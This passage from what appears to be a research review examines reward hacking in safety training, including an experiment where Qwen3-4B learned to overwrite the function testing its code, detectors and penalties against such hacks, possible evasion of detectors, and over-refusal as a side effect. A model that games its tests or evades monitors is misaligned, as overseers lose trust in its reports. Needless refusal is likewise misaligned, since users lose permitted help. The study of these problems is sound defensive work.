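| Flagged features penalised | 0.41 | 8.2 | 91.2 |
| Flagged features kept under a limit | 0.45 | 8.8 | 90.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the policy's cleanest answers | 0.71 | 11.5 | 90.2 |

Penalising the flagged features cut needless refusals by about two thirds, without increasing how often the policy answered harmful requests. However, the new methods had an advantage over the simpler ones in this comparison, because only they used labelled examples of the failure in question.

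Beigi and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 such examples are enough. Over-refusals are easy to collect, but the human audit in the Jev study showed that harm missed by a scorer is not. The method can't be used to look for a kind of hacking that nobody has recognised yet.

### Intervening during training

Researchers can also use a detector during training. In one set of experiments, they trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the function that tested its code. Without intervention, the model exploited the loophole on 79 per cent of test problems. The researchers then either penalised the answers that a detector flagged or excluded them from the update, repeating each setting three times.

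With a perfect detector, penalties reduced hacking to almost zero, and leaving answers out reduced it to 0.9 per cent. The policy also solved more problems than one trained with no loophole. When the researchers made the detector wrong 10 per cent of the time, one of the three runs with penalties still learned the hack, and the average hacking rate was 15 per cent.

The size of the penalty helps explain that failure. A correct answer earned 3.5 points, including 0.5 for its format, and the penalty cancelled the other 3. If the detector catches nine hacks in ten, a hack still earns an average of

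0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Hacking gets a higher reward than an honest but wrong answer, which gets 0.5. Subtracting a further third of a point from each flagged answer would remove this advantage.

A detector's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well penalties based on it worked. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only about 80 per cent of the time during training, yet penalties based on it eliminated the hack. An LLM judge was right about half the time but caught 85 to 95 per cent of hacks. Its penalties gave some protection, but they also fell on honest answers, which considerably reduced the model's programming ability. In safety training, the equivalent side effect would probably be over-refusal.

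In runs where the policy adopted the hack, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. In one of these runs, the policy's answers grew longer, and the LLM judge was worse at assessing long answers. There were too few runs to be sure that the policy had learned to evade detection.

### Why a check stops being independent

Adding a second judge to the reward improves the reward, but that judge can then no longer serve as an independent check. Suppose two judges each miss 5 per cent of a policy's harmful answers, and their errors are independent. If only one supplies the reward, training may favour the answers it misses, but the other will still catch 95 per cent of them. If both supply the reward, only 0.25 per cent of harmful answers get past them at first, but training may then make those answers more common, and neither judge can detect the increase.

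The distance measure from Miao and colleagues has this problem. Once the reward penalises distant answers, training will produce fewer of them whether or not reward hacking has stopped. The GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence because GPT-4's judgements were not part of the reward.

Training on a check weakens it far more than using it to decide when to stop training. Choosing one of ten saved versions of a policy applies at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, of selection, while training can move a policy by hundreds of nats. A team that tries many settings and keeps the best-scoring one applies more selection with each try, so it needs fresh prompts or another judge for the final test. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can also serve as a check. OpenAI's stated practice as of September 2026 is not to show it to automated graders during training.

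### Matching the measure to the scorer

The useful measure for a phrase-matching reward is to test the rule before training on answers it is likely to score wrongly, such as an apology followed by harmful instructions or safe advice that contains no listed phrase, and then rewrite it. Scoring thousands of such answers takes almost no compute. An ensemble of identical phrase matchers would not help, because they would all give the same score, and a KL penalty can't separate answers that the rule scores equally.

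No one appears to have published a test of how much repeated patching improves a hand-written safety reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) added a length correction to related methods, which train directly on preferences. The correction changed the trade-off between distance and win rate, but it didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. This suggests caution about patching, since closing one known loophole can leave the policy free to find others.

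Learned reward models benefit most from fresh labels on the current policy's answers, which can correct errors that every member of an ensemble shares. Ensembles are more useful between rounds of labelling, especially if their members come from different pretrained models, but they don't remove the need to keep comparisons from earlier rounds.

An LLM-graded rule can be patched by changing the grader's instructions. Wang and colleagues gave their judge stricter instructions, which helped it recognise a known trick in finished answers. Whether a policy trained under the new prompt would find another trick is untested.

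A team can use two safety classifiers and take the harsher verdict. On WildGuardTest, requiring both Jev and WildGuard to confidently pass an answer would have held back 14 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev confidently passed. The pair would need the same four-stage validation as a single classifier. It would also combine both classifiers' false alarms, which strengthens the incentive to refuse safe requests.
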